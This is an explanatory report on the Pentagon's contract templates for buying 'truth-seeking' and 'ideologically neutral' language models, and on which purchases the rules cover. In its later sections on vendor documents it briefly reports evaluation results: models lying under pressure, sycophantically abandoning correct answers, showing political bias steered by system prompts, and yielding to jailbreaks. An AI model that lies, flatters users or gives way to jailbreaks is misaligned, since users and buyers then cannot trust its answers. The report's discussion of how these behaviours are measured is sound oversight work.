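# The Pentagon's contract templates for "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral" AI

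## What the Pentagon memo is and where its rules come from

On October 20, 2026, John Tenaglia, who heads contracting policy at the US Department of Defense, sent the department's acquisition leaders a memo on buying large language models (LLMs). An LLM is an AI model, trained on large amounts of data, that writes natural-language answers to users' prompts. The law firm McCarter & English (2026) gives chatbots, auto-complete writing aids and translation tools as examples. The memo provides contract templates for two requirements. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be nonpartisan and bars its developer from deliberately building in partisan judgments that the user cannot see. President Donald Trump set both requirements for all federal agencies in a July 2025 executive order, which calls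 them the Unbiased AI Principles.

Tenaglia's full title is Principal Director for Defense Pricing, Contracting, and Acquisition Policy. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the memo went to acquisition leaders in the Army, Navy and Air Force departments, in the Special Operations, Cyber and Transportation commands, and in the defense agencies and field activities. (Pentagon documents now use "DoW", for Department of War, the name the Trump administration prefers.) Tenaglia told these offices that they must comply with the White House directives, but described the attachments as "adaptable templates" whose wording each component could fit to the context and risk of a purchase.

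There are three attachments. One is a memorandum in which the requiring activity, the military office that needs the product, chooses how much transparency to demand from the vendor. Another contains standard language listing the documents vendors must provide to show compliance. The third is language for the part of the contract that describes the work.

The attachments follow the order of a federal purchase. The requiring activity first works out what it needs. A contracting officer, the official who can sign, change and end government contracts, then issues a solicitation, which invites offers and states what they must contain. Vendors send proposals, officials evaluate them, and the contracting officer makes the award. The contract includes either a statement of work, which says what the contractor must deliver, or a performance work statement, which defines the work by the results required.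 The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to that department's contracting officers, describes who does what when the product is AI. The contracting officer records during planning whether the purchase includes AI functions. If it does, the requiring activity assesses the system's likely impact, normally before the solicitation goes out. Accuracy thresholds and a plan for bias testing then go into the solicitation and the description of the work, and the system must undergo validation testing before operational use.

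Most of this buying happens under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's general purchasing rules, which the Pentagon supplements with its own regulation, as the Department of Defense's *DoD RFO Deviation Part 1* sets out. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that agencies have also used agreements outside the federal acquisition regulations to develop more advanced AI. It also found that some agencies bought AI as a product, while officials also described buying it as an ongoing service from the vendor. The difference matters for a requirement about a model's answers because a vendor who runs a service can change the model after the contract is signed.

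### The 2025 executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which the Federal Register published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on July 23, 2025, along with two other AI orders. TechRepublic reported in *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* that the other two set up a program to export American AI and opened federal land to data centers, and that all three accompanied an AI Action Plan that pushes for less regulation. An order about what models may say seems somewhat at odds with that push, but its text says the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private marketplace, while as a buyer it has an obligation not to procure models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". Developers therefore remain free to sell models of any slant to anyone else.

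The order cites three incidents as its reasons but doesn't name a company or product. In pictures of Vikings, the Founding Fathers and the Pope, one model showed people of a different race or sex from the real ones. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but complied with the same request for people of other races. A third responded that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Two of the three incidents involve images, although the order applies to purchases of LLMs, which it defines by their natural-language responses. The order explains only the first incident, which it attributes to the developer training the model to put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of accuracy.

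The order names only one ideology, DEI, and defines it broadly. Its definition of DEI in AI includes suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how outputs represent the races and sexes, and discriminating by race or sex. It also includes "incorporation" of concepts such as critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. This last item is the hardest to apply because the order does not distinguish incorporating a concept from explaining it. For example, what researchers have found about unconscious bias is a factual question, and a truthful answer has to use the concept.

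### What the two principles require

Agency heads may procure only LLMs "developed in accordance with" the two principles. That phrase refers to how a company built its model, but most of the text that follows describes how the model answers.

Truth-seeking has three parts:

- LLMs must be truthful when a prompt seeks "factual information or analysis".
- They must prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity".
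- They must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is "incomplete or contradictory".

As worded, the duty of truthfulness does not cover requests for poems or fiction. Where it does apply, it allows no margin of error, although every current model makes some factual mistakes.

The ideological neutrality requirement has two sentences. Under the first, LLMs must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". Under the second, developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into the outputs, unless the user's prompt calls for those judgments or the user can readily find them. The first sentence has no intent requirement and no exception for disclosure, so a company that published a partisan instruction to its model would have a good argument under the second sentence but a poor one under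 the first.

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, restated the principles for agencies in its memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The memorandum follows the order almost word for word, but its sentence about dogmas ends before "such as DEI". The Department of Energy letter also leaves the phrase out. On paper this makes the requirement even-handed, since a contract that copies OMB's version singles out no side. It is less clear how much the omission changes in practice, because OMB gives no reason for it, presents the principles as those of the order, and cannot amend an order the president has signed. Neither text defines "ideological dogma", and the only example in either is the order's mention of DEI.

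### How a developer shapes a model's answers

Whether a developer has "encoded" a judgment depends on what developers do to a model, and they can influence its answers at several stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across an enormous body of text. The choice of text affects which facts and framings the model picks up. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller set of selected examples or graded answers, and it can change how the model handles a contested question or what it declines to discuss. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions in ordinary language before the user's own prompt. Filters check requests or answers and block some of them. The OMB memo lists all of these among the things an agency may ask about. It adds that a vendor who did not develop the model may have added its own prompts, fine-tuning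 and filters. The answer a military user sees can therefore reflect the decisions of two or more companies.

Anyone can read a system prompt and see whether it favors a party, but the results of pre-training and fine-tuning lie in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, where no one can look up a political judgment. To assess those stages, a buyer has to rely on the developer's description or test the model's behavior. A model might also lean to one side only because its training text did, without anyone at the company choosing or noticing the lean. The sentence about developers does not seem to cover this case. The sentence about models might, depending on whether a model can "manipulate" a response when no person meant it to.

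The executive order makes some allowance for these difficulties. It required OMB's guidance to account for technical limits on compliance, avoid over-prescription, and let vendors meet the principles in different ways. For ideological neutrality, the guidance had to let vendors satisfy the requirement to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. It also had to avoid, where practicable, making vendors hand over weights and other sensitive technical data. The order has no similar provision for meeting the truth-seeking principle through disclosure, though in practice an agency will rely on much the same documents to judge both.

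### From the White House to the Pentagon

The order gave OMB 120 days, until November 20, 2025. OMB Director Russell Vought issued the memo three weeks late, on December 11. It requires agencies to get enough information from vendors to determine whether an LLM complies, and to write compliance into the contract. It names no forbidden model and sets no passing score. The title of Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) reflects the difference between the order's aim and OMB's method. Companies could still put their federal contracts at risk if officials see their models as violating the guidelines, as Axios noted in *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025).

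Jose Arrieta, a former federal acquisition and technology executive, told Federal News Network that month that OMB had used acquisition policy instead of issuing a rule. He welcomed the memo but thought it left contracting staff with hard questions, such as how to audit a model or which failures justify ending a contract for cause. "This is going to require new acquisition templates," he said. Forty-three agencies had already signed up for AI tools under contracts that the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, had arranged. Some enterprise licenses cost a dollar or less.

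The OMB memo requires the new terms in any LLM solicitation or order issued after December 11, 2025. It also told agencies to update their procurement policies by March 11, 2026, and to give their staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Federal News Network presented March 11 as the date from which agencies would have to add the terms, but it is the deadline for revising policies. Military contracting officers buying an LLM within the memo's scope (it exempts national security systems, among other things) therefore had to include the terms for ten months before Tenaglia sent them standard wording, about seven months after the policy deadline.

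On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026). It bars the department from using models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses to user prompts". It also directs the Chief Digital and AI Office to establish benchmarks for model objectivity within 90 days, by about April 9, and to make them a primary criterion in procurement. On January 12, in a speech that Inside Government Contracts quoted in *Pentagon releases artificial intelligence strategy* (2026), Hegseth defined responsible AI at the department partly as "objectively truthful AI capabilities".

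The Department of War strategy overlaps with the Unbiased AI Principles but does not implement them. It cites neither the 2025 executive order nor the OMB memo, and it contains no procedure for documenting a vendor's compliance with them. It objects to ideology that interferes with truthful answers, which combines truth-seeking and ideological neutrality into one test. The executive order keeps the two separate, with some reason, because a model's answers can be accurate in every sentence and still be partisan in which facts they include. The strategy also seeks to measure models with benchmarks, whereas the October templates, according to Harper, rely on documents that vendors submit.

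Another part of the strategy makes careful checking harder. Hegseth wanted the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release and made that, too, a primary procurement criterion. In the same document, the Pentagon plans to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading models. A month is a short time for an office to review a vendor's documents and perhaps test the model, and it will have to do this again for each new release.

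Tenaglia's office was meanwhile rewriting the purchasing rules more generally. According to the Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA), the office announced 47 departures from the old Federal Acquisition Regulation text between January 26 and March 6, and the last of them took effect on March 16, five days after OMB's deadline. This work may help explain the delay, though DCMA does not connect the two in its account. No public Pentagon procedure for the two principles appears to predate October 20, but the department may have had an internal one.

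Other departments moved at different speeds. In February, before the deadline, the Department of the Interior's *Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) set out procedures for buying AI. The Department of Energy issued its letter on May 8, two months after the deadline. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that GSA took public comments on its own clause, made some of the changes industry groups had asked for, and set October 19 as the effective date. The Pentagon memo is dated the next day.

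The Pentagon had ten months of other agencies' work to draw on, and at least part of its text comes from OMB. Harper quotes a sentence from one attachment about how the information a buyer can get depends on the seller's place in the software supply chain. It is OMB's sentence with "contractor" in place of "vendor". The Pentagon leaves more to the buyer than its civilian counterparts do. The Department of Energy tells its contracting officers to insert one fixed clause in the contracts its letter covers, while Tenaglia's memo gives military buyers a draft they can edit.

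## Deciding whether a purchase is covered

Before editing a template, a contracting officer has to decide whether the Unbiased AI Principles belong in the contract. The OMB memo binds every executive and military department and applies to "any LLM procured by an agency", however the agency plans to deploy or modify it. The memo exempts national security systems, models under free open-source licenses, and AI that contractors use incidentally. Agencies can decide whether to apply the principles to models they build themselves and to AI models other than LLMs.

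### Is the product an LLM, or does it contain one?

Neither the executive order nor the OMB memo sets a minimum price or number of users, so a one-dollar LLM license counts. The order defines an LLM by its ability to write natural-language responses, which a staff chatbot plainly meets. An email filter that uses a language model to sort messages is a less obvious case, since its users see only folders. The model can still write natural language, which suggests the filter is covered, although the two principles would apply to little of what it does.

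The rule also covers LLMs that vendors build into other software or services, and agencies must ask how those LLMs were developed and how they operate. OMB gives the example of a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents for a security team. OMB expects truth-seeking to matter more than neutrality for that tool. A product's purpose therefore affects what the agency asks about, but it doesn't exempt the purchase from the rule.

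The OMB memo covers a writing assistant built into an office suite, even if most of the price pays for the word processor and spreadsheets. The Department of Energy's letter is narrower and applies only where an AI system or the use of LLMs is "a predominant function" of what the department is buying. The letter says a widely available commercial product with AI as a minor element may be exempt, and gives Microsoft Office as the example.

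Energy took that second exception from an earlier OMB memorandum on how agencies use AI, M-25-21 of April 2025. The December memo has no such exception. Energy's letter isn't entirely consistent on this point. A later passage requires the new terms in any order for an AI system or service that "utilizes LLM", so a contracting officer there could find support for either answer.

Energy's approach has a practical advantage, because so much office software now includes some AI that a full document request for every product would take up a lot of staff time. But "predominant" refers to how much of the product is AI, while the risk depends more on how many people rely on its answers. For many employees, the assistant in the word processor may be the LLM they use most. Harper describes no similar threshold in the Pentagon memo, so a military buyer has no evident basis for exempting an office suite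 on this ground.

The Energy Department also left out its management and operating contracts, under which companies and universities run sites such as the national laboratories. It said the policy was difficult to apply to basic and applied research and promised further guidance.

It is less clear whether the rule applies when a vendor adds an AI assistant to a software suite the government already has. OMB suggests that agencies consider asking for updated disclosures when a vendor adds AI features to an LLM under contract, but a contract for a suite without an LLM was not an LLM contract. Whether adding the assistant makes it one is a matter of judgment until the government places its next order, when the rule clearly applies.

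### Is it part of a national security system?

The U.S. Code's *Title 44* defines a national security system as an information system, run by an agency or on its behalf, that meets any of six tests. The first five concern what the system does:

- It involves intelligence activities.
- It involves cryptologic (code-making and code-breaking) activities related to national security.
- It involves command and control of military forces.
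- It involves equipment that is integral to a weapon.
- It is "critical to the direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions".

Under the sixth test, a system qualifies whatever it does if the procedures for classified information protect it at all times.

Congress made an exception for "routine administrative and business applications" and named payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management as examples. The exception applies only to the fifth test, which concerns mission-critical systems. An unclassified payroll system therefore falls outside the definition even if a mission would suffer without it. The definition still includes a payroll system that holds classified records, because the sixth test has no exception for routine work.

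Under *Guideline for Identifying an Information System as a National Security System* (Barker, 2003), the head of each agency designates an information security official to decide which systems qualify, so the contracting officer doesn't make that decision. NIST, the federal standards institute, developed the guideline with the Defense Department, and Energy's letter still lists it as a reference. It turns the six tests into a checklist on which a single "yes" is enough for a system to qualify. Agencies may use another method as long as they decide by the statutory definition alone.

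Barker's explanations leave room for disagreement. He limits the exception to systems used "exclusively" for routine business, a word that isn't in the statute. He also says a system isn't routine if deployed forces urgently depend on it, although the statute lists logistics as an example of routine work. An AI tool that helps units in combat order spare parts could therefore be classed as routine or not. His definition of intelligence activities covers everything that the governing executive order allows intelligence agencies to do. Read literally, this could include a drafting assistant at the Defense Intelligence Agency, and the exception for routine work wouldn't exempt it because that exception doesn't apply to the first test.

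A system's status can also change. If the manager of a military mission decides that an existing system has become critical to it, the manager must report this to the designated official, and the system loses the status when the need ends. An agency that disputes a system's status can take the matter to OMB and the interagency Committee on National Security Systems. An office could in principle seek the status to avoid the new AI terms, but that seems like a lot of trouble to avoid some paperwork, since the status brings its own security requirements and Barker warns against changing it casually.

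A staff chatbot on an unclassified network shows how the tests work. The Pentagon offers several on GenAI.mil, a website that opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. The site had drawn more than 1.7 million users by August 31, 2026, when the department added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, MeriTalk reported. Joint Base San Antonio says the site is open only to people on the department's nonclassified network. ChatGPT Mil supports unclassified work including planning, policy, logistics and administration, according to Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

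Most of this is ordinary office work, so the principles should apply. But the site's security rating doesn't settle the question. All three chatbots are cleared for Impact Level 5, which the *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* from DISA, the Pentagon's information technology agency, assigns to both controlled unclassified information and national security systems. Microsoft's description of the level lists the same two categories and refers readers to Barker's guideline for identifying the second. "Planning" is also ambiguous, since it could mean planning a conference or an operation. The contracting officer can expect the rule to apply but still needs the security official's determination on file.

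A classified targeting tool with an LLM inside it is exempt simply because it handles classified information, and it probably involves command and control or a weapon as well.

#### Why this exemption matters more at the Pentagon

The memo's exemption for national security systems isn't limited to the Pentagon, though Crowell & Moring describes it as covering those "managed by the Department of Defense". Energy applies it to its own systems. But the Pentagon commands forces, operates weapons and runs large intelligence agencies, so a much larger share of its LLM purchases probably qualifies than at a department such as Interior. The Department of War strategy also includes plans to give staff access to leading models at "all classification levels". The exemption depends on the system rather than the model, so the same model could come with the new terms on an unclassified network and without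 them on a classified one. A single order that serves both networks must include the terms for the unclassified part.

OMB exempts national security systems on the grounds that other policies already govern them, including the Pentagon's responsible AI strategy and its directive on autonomous weapons. It still encourages agencies to apply the memo to these systems "to the extent practicable", and it doesn't suggest that the other policies contain the two principles.

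Much of this would be practicable for the targeting tool. Truth-seeking matters there because an invented detail about a building could get people killed. Political neutrality will rarely come up. A vendor that has already documented the same model for an unclassified purchase could submit those documents again. The feedback channel would need more work because a user can't send a classified answer to a vendor's ordinary inbox.

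Harper reports no separate rule for national security systems in the Pentagon memo. The White House directives that Tenaglia told offices to follow exempt those systems, so that instruction alone doesn't extend the terms to classified tools. An office could still choose to use the templates there, because they are adaptable. The memo's recipients include Cyber Command, which presumably buys much of its technology for exempt systems. Its inclusion may mean Tenaglia expected some voluntary use, or only that every command also buys ordinary office software.

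Even if the OMB memo doesn't cover a purchase, the vendor may still face an objectivity test. As quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, Hegseth's January order on objectivity benchmarks has no exception for national security systems.

### Is the model free and open source?

In a footnote, OMB exempts LLMs acquired under "a free, open-source license" from the memo, but it advises agencies to set up procedures for checking these models against the two principles before using them. An agency may have no vendor to ask for documents or hold to a contract, so it would have to do the checking itself.

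Suppose an Air Force office downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and runs it on its own servers. If the license is free and open source, the exemption clearly applies. But some developers of open-weight models attach conditions, such as limits on commercial use or on the kinds of work the model may do. OMB doesn't define "open-source", so the office has to judge whether such a license qualifies, probably with a lawyer's help. A free trial of a closed commercial model doesn't qualify, because it doesn't come with an open-source license.

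The exemption also depends on how the government gets the model. If a company fine-tunes the same open-weight model, adds a search tool and sells the result to the Air Force, the Air Force is buying a product with an LLM in it, and the ordinary rule should apply. A cloud company that charges only for running the unmodified model is harder to classify, because the license is still free but the government is paying for the model's answers. OMB wrote the general rule to cover any procured LLM, so the safer reading is that the rule covers the paid service too.

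### Does only the contractor use the AI?

The memo doesn't govern AI that a contractor uses "incidentally" for administrative purposes while performing a contract. OMB's example is AI that the contractor chooses to use when the work doesn't call for it or depend on it. A consultant who drafts invoices with a chatbot fits this description, because the government asked for advice and the consultant could have written the invoices without AI.

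The answer becomes uncertain if the same consultant uses the chatbot to write the report that the government is paying for. Drafting the main deliverable isn't an administrative purpose, so the exemption doesn't fit. But the memo's main rule covers LLMs that an agency procures, and here the government is buying only a report, so on the most natural reading the principles don't apply. If the statement of work requires the consultant to provide an AI tool that officials will use, the rule plainly covers the purchase. A contractor that runs an LLM every day to produce summaries for a military staff falls between these two cases, and the contracting officer has to judge whether the government is buying summaries or access to a model.

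### Is it another kind of model, or one the agency builds?

The executive order required OMB to specify factors for deciding whether the principles should apply to models other than LLMs and to LLMs that agencies develop. The memo's appendix has a section named for these factors, but it lists few. For image, voice and other generative tools, agencies should use the guidance to shape their document requests "where practicable". If an agency decides the requirements should apply to such a model, it must put the terms in the solicitation or order.

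The memo therefore lets each agency decide whether to cover a standalone image generator. Crowell & Moring finds this flexibility notable because the order objected to altered pictures of historical figures. The same problem could recur in a product that an agency leaves out. An agency might sensibly decide based on what the pictures are for, since an office that makes historical training material has more reason to demand accuracy than one that generates slide backgrounds. Many chatbots now also produce images. The rule applies to the purchase of such a chatbot because it contains an LLM, but the principles are written to govern LLMs, so it is not entirely clear whether they cover pictures from a separate model behind the same chat window.

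An agency that develops its own model may have no vendor and no contract in which to put the terms. OMB expects the agency to document its own work instead. At a minimum, the record should explain how the agency trained the model, how it evaluates it, what controls are built in, and how the development team considers users' feedback. OMB mentions small language models here as well as large ones. If an agency buys a commercial LLM and then fine-tunes it, the main rule applies, because it covers a procured model even if the agency modifies it later.

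### Existing contracts and the memo's expiry

Coverage also depends on the date of the purchase. OMB's start date of December 11, 2025 applies to orders as well as solicitations, so a new order under an older contract needs the terms. The executive order instead covers each LLM contract that an agency enters into after the date of OMB's guidance. A contract signed in March 2026 after a solicitation in November 2025 should therefore include the terms, because the executive order covers it even though OMB's wording does not.

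OMB advises agencies to add the terms to existing LLM contracts "to the extent practicable", and to do so before exercising an option that extends the contract. An option is the government's right, written into the original contract, to buy more or to continue for another period. An option that only adds user licenses doesn't trigger this deadline.

Suppose an Army command signed a two-year chatbot contract in February 2025, with an option for a third year that falls due in February 2027. The command should already be trying to add the terms, and OMB expects it to succeed by February 2027 at the latest. The timing helps the command because a vendor normally has to agree to new terms in a signed contract, and it has the most reason to agree when it wants the extension.

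If the vendor refuses, the command has to judge whether to extend the contract anyway. The rule doesn't clearly forbid the extension, because OMB wrote "should" and "to the extent practicable", and the executive order adds that changes must be "consistent with contract terms". The command could record why it couldn't get the change and exercise the option, or it could let the contract end and hold a new competition with the terms in the solicitation. A new competition follows the policy more closely but might leave the staff without a chatbot for months.

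If the parties add the terms and the contract runs to February 2028, the contract will outlast the OMB memo, which expires on December 11, 2027 unless OMB's director extends it. The expiry wouldn't remove terms already in a contract. Energy's letter also stays in force until that department replaces or cancels it.

The executive order has no expiry date either. It requires compliance terms in new LLM contracts and contains no exemption for national security systems. Instead, it directs OMB to make exceptions "as appropriate", which OMB did in the memo. If the memo lapses without a successor, the order's requirement would remain, but the exemption for systems such as a classified targeting tool would have no force. An agency could argue that OMB's exceptions still show how to read the order, but a new memo would be a safer basis for leaving out the terms.

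Other buyers' scope rules may also matter. For example, a General Services Administration contract that a military office orders through may contain that agency's own AI clause. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause is available for immediate use.

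## Choosing which documents to ask the vendor for

Once an office knows that the rule covers its purchase, it has to decide how much documentation to request from the vendor. At the Pentagon, the requiring activity makes that choice on the memo's first template, and the contracting officer can then put it into the solicitation.

Harper doesn't list the options on the form, but the OMB memo limits what they can be. It names four items that agencies "must request" in every LLM solicitation, and a longer list of items they may add if the planned use calls for them. Because the White House directives are mandatory, the requiring activity can't use the form to drop any of the four and can only choose from the longer list.

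The requiring activity is a sensible choice for this job because it knows who will use the product and for what. But it also wants the product, and every extra request could delay delivery or put off a vendor, so it has some reason to ask for little. It may also have nobody on staff who can interpret a bias evaluation. At the Department of Energy, the chief information officer's staff and the chief AI officer take part in impact assessments. If the system will be a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, for example, the chief AI officer must agree in writing before the award, and lawyers and cybersecurity officials must also review it. Harper reports no such second signature on the Pentagon form, though a component could add one.

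Energy's clause also lets the government request most of the additional information at any time during the contract, whereas the Pentagon form has the office choose in advance. Choosing in advance lets vendors know what the work involves before they bid and lets officials read the documents before they buy. Energy's approach is more useful when a problem appears after the award, although by then the staff may depend on the product. A military office could request some documents in advance and reserve the right to request others later.

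### The minimum set

The four required items are an acceptable use policy, a card describing the model, resources for users and a channel for feedback.

The original developer usually writes the acceptable use policy, which sets rules for how customers may use the model. Because the rules are for customers, they reveal little about whether the model's answers are true, but they may give a hint about neutrality. If a policy bans "misinformation" on a contested subject, for example, the company has taken a view on that subject and may have trained the model to reflect it, but the office can't tell from the policy whether it did. The office may also find limits that conflict with Hegseth's demand, quoted by the R Street Institute, for models without usage constraints on lawful military work.

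The card is the most informative of the four. Developers use the names loosely, but generally a model card describes the trained model, a system card describes the model together with its filters and other safeguards, and a data card describes the training data. OMB expects summaries of the training process, known risks and benchmark scores, and notes that few vendors produce all three kinds of card. Energy's clause is more demanding. It requires a data card "or equivalent" as well as documentation of the system's capabilities and risks, so some vendors will have to write new documentation.

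A new model may have no card. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI published no safety report when it released Grok 4 in July 2025. An office trying to meet Hegseth's 30-day goal for adopting new models could likewise find that the vendor has not published a card.

User resources include tutorials and developer guides. The developer may write them, or the company that built the product around the model. They can tell staff which tasks the model does badly and how to make it cite sources, but because they are instructions, they contain little evidence of how well the model follows the two principles. They might still matter for neutrality, because the principle's exception for disclosed judgments depends on what the user can find, and a soldier using the chatbot can't see a document in a contracting officer's file. A user guide would be a natural place to disclose such judgments.

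The feedback channel can be as simple as an email inbox where users report answers that violate the principles. A buyer learns nothing from it before the purchase, since nobody has complained yet. Afterward it will catch some errors, but users report answers they notice and dislike, so they may not report a plausible falsehood. Energy requires vendors to sort and address the reports and to summarize them when asked. OMB's minimum doesn't go that far, so a military office that wants summaries should ask for them.

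### What one supplier's card contains

Grok is one of the three chatbots on GenAI.mil. SpaceXAI, also known as xAI, published the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* on August 12, 2026. Nearly half of the card's roughly 40 pages cover coding, office work, engineering and AI research.

It contains several figures that bear on truth-seeking. On SpaceXAI's internal factuality test, Grok 4.6's hallucination rate, which measures how often it made unsupported or fabricated claims when asked for information, was 1.7%. Its dishonesty rate was 1.90% on a test that pressures the model to lie, and it answered 81.6% of questions correctly on a test that requires several searches. The older Grok 4.5 did better on all three, with 0.98%, 0.67% and 85.3%. The differences are small and SpaceXAI gives no margins of error, but a buyer shouldn't assume that the newest model is the most truthful.

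These rates are hard to apply to a military office because SpaceXAI doesn't describe the subjects of its factuality questions and ran the test through its coding agent. The same model might do better or worse in a chatbot that answers questions about travel rules.

The Grok 4.6 card has almost nothing on neutrality. SpaceXAI says its behavior tests cover "neutrality", among other things, but reports only the lying test and one for sycophancy, the tendency to give up a correct answer when the user insists on a wrong one. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* did include a measure called Epistemic Bias. The company compared the model's responses to opposing framings of the same question, looking for answers that favored one side of a contentious issue or gave an opinion where the model should have stayed neutral. The bias rate was 20.4%, which SpaceXAI called "contained". It didn't identify the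 topics or the direction of the bias, so the model could lean left on some questions and right on others, or always lean the same way. The Grok 4.6 card omits this measure without giving a reason. SpaceXAI already has the test, so an office could ask for the new model's result.

SpaceXAI also gives little detail about how it made the model. It describes the training data only as public data, internally generated data and other data to which the company had rights. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, which scores the company on what it discloses, gave it zero for identifying the main sources of user data in its training. The Grok 4.6 card mentions system prompts that steer the model toward "honesty and truth-seeking" but doesn't print them.

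An office also has to check that the card describes the product it is buying. SpaceXAI adds filters on "some deployment surfaces", and GenAI.mil isn't among the channels it lists. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that military staff use "approved versions" of Grok and ChatGPT, and that the Pentagon describes ChatGPT Mil as tailored to warfighters' needs. These versions may give the same answers as the commercial ones, but the public card is weak evidence that they do. The office should ask which version it will get and how that version's prompts and filters differ from the commercial ones.

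Cards also go out of date. SpaceXAI corrected several Grok 4.6 results, including those for the lying test, five days after publishing the card. OpenAI likewise revised health scores in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) after finding that it had set up the evaluations wrongly. Corrections are a good sign about a developer, but they mean that the contract file needs the revision date as well as the card. On September 21, less than six weeks after the Grok 4.6 card appeared, SpaceXAI released a successor built on a new and larger base model (*Introducing Grok 4.7*, 2026), so the older card is a poor guide to how the new model answers.

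### The enhanced set

OMB lets agencies ask for more when the minimum isn't enough, as long as the requests focus on actions "directly relevant" to the two principles. Its list covers how the developer trained and evaluated the model, what the customer can control, and what other companies have changed.

#### Training, prompts and filters

An agency can ask what the developer did in training that affected factuality and grounding (tying answers to source material). Of the things a buyer can ask for, this comes closest to the executive order's phrase about how a company developed its model. The developer might say that it rewarded the model for admitting when it didn't know something. But a description of these efforts doesn't show whether they worked, and companies guard the details. OpenAI's account of the GPT-6 Astra training data mentions little beyond diverse datasets and a filtering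 process that reduces personal information. An agency will probably get a better answer to a narrow question than to a general one. It could ask, for example, what the developer did to reduce invented facts and how much its measurements improved.

System prompts are easier to assess, and OMB is most interested in instructions for cases where reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. Prompts probably affect political answers. The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions under system prompts that xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By July 11, 2025, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions and to the left on about a third, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

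The same test shows a weakness in requesting the prompt, which a vendor can replace soon after handing it over. A harmless prompt also doesn't rule out a bias from training. Some developers will object that their prompts are confidential or would help people get around the safeguards. The office could offer to read them in confidence, but then the user wouldn't see them.

For content filters, OMB asks only what types of output the vendor restricts, which is about the right amount of detail. A filter that blocks jokes about one party but not the other would make a neutral model partisan, and the user would see only a refusal. But the exact rules of a filter against weapons advice would help someone evade it, and they have little to do with either principle.

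In red-teaming, testers try to provoke bad behavior. OMB wants to know whether the vendor uses it continuously to guard against bias. Much of what developers publish about red-teaming concerns danger instead. SpaceXAI reports that Grok 4.6 gave in to 0.04% of standard jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, and OpenAI's fixed set of such attacks covers biology, violence and cybersecurity. An office that asks for "red-teaming results" without mentioning bias could receive many irrelevant pages. Even if the request mentions bias, the vendor chooses the testers and decides which failures to report. It is worth asking specifically for the failures the vendor hasn't fixed.

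#### Development abroad and foreign rules

OMB lists two questions about other countries: what training or development took place outside the United States and where, and what the developer changed to comply with a foreign government's regulations. The reason to ask is clearest when a foreign government censors political speech, because a model built to satisfy that government might avoid the same subjects with American users. A filter added for another country's hate speech law could also affect American users if the company sells the same version everywhere.

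Location is only a rough guide here. A company may employ people in a dozen countries to grade answers, and a list of those countries wouldn't show whether its model leans ideologically. A vendor that fine-tuned someone else's open-weight model may not know where all the earlier work took place. Some foreign rules don't affect what a model says, because they concern things like privacy notices or labels. The Energy Department left both questions out of its clause. An office that includes them would do better to ask only about changes that affect the answers in the version it is buying.

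#### Evaluations

Bias evaluations are the most direct evidence of neutrality on the list. OMB asks for the results and the method, and gives the example of paired prompts that differ only in political side. It also lists scores for bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy on ambiguous and straightforward questions, sometimes across languages.

The objection is that vendors choose the questions and the scoring, and may choose which results to publish. The Grok 4.5 figure shows how little a reader can learn from a single number without knowing the topics and the direction. Still, a vendor that has already run the tests can meet the request with little effort, and if it hasn't run them, the office learns that. An office that can't interpret the results should find someone who can before it puts them on the form.

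#### Customer controls and changes by other companies

Some of the enhanced items are product features, including system instructions that the customer can add, tools for comparing outputs, and citations that show where an answer came from. These let an office correct some problems itself, and citations help users check a claim, although a model can cite a source that doesn't support it. An office can learn little from these controls about how the model behaves without them. Adding its own instructions can also create new problems, because the vendor may never have tested that configuration.

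The last item applies when the vendor didn't develop the model. OMB asks such a vendor to disclose any controls it added to change the output. There is little reason not to ask for this, because the vendor should know what it changed, and if it changed nothing it can say so in one sentence. Energy also wants the vendor to explain how it expects the changes to affect the model's behavior and bias. That is harder to answer, because a vendor that hasn't tested its changes can only guess.

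### Why the office shouldn't ask for the weights

OMB advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, requirements that compel vendors to disclose sensitive technical data "such as specific model weights". This seems right for a closed commercial model. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without paying for it and can remove its safeguards, so few developers would hand them over for an office chatbot. Even with the weights, an agency would still have to ask the model questions to find a political lean, and it can do that through an ordinary account.

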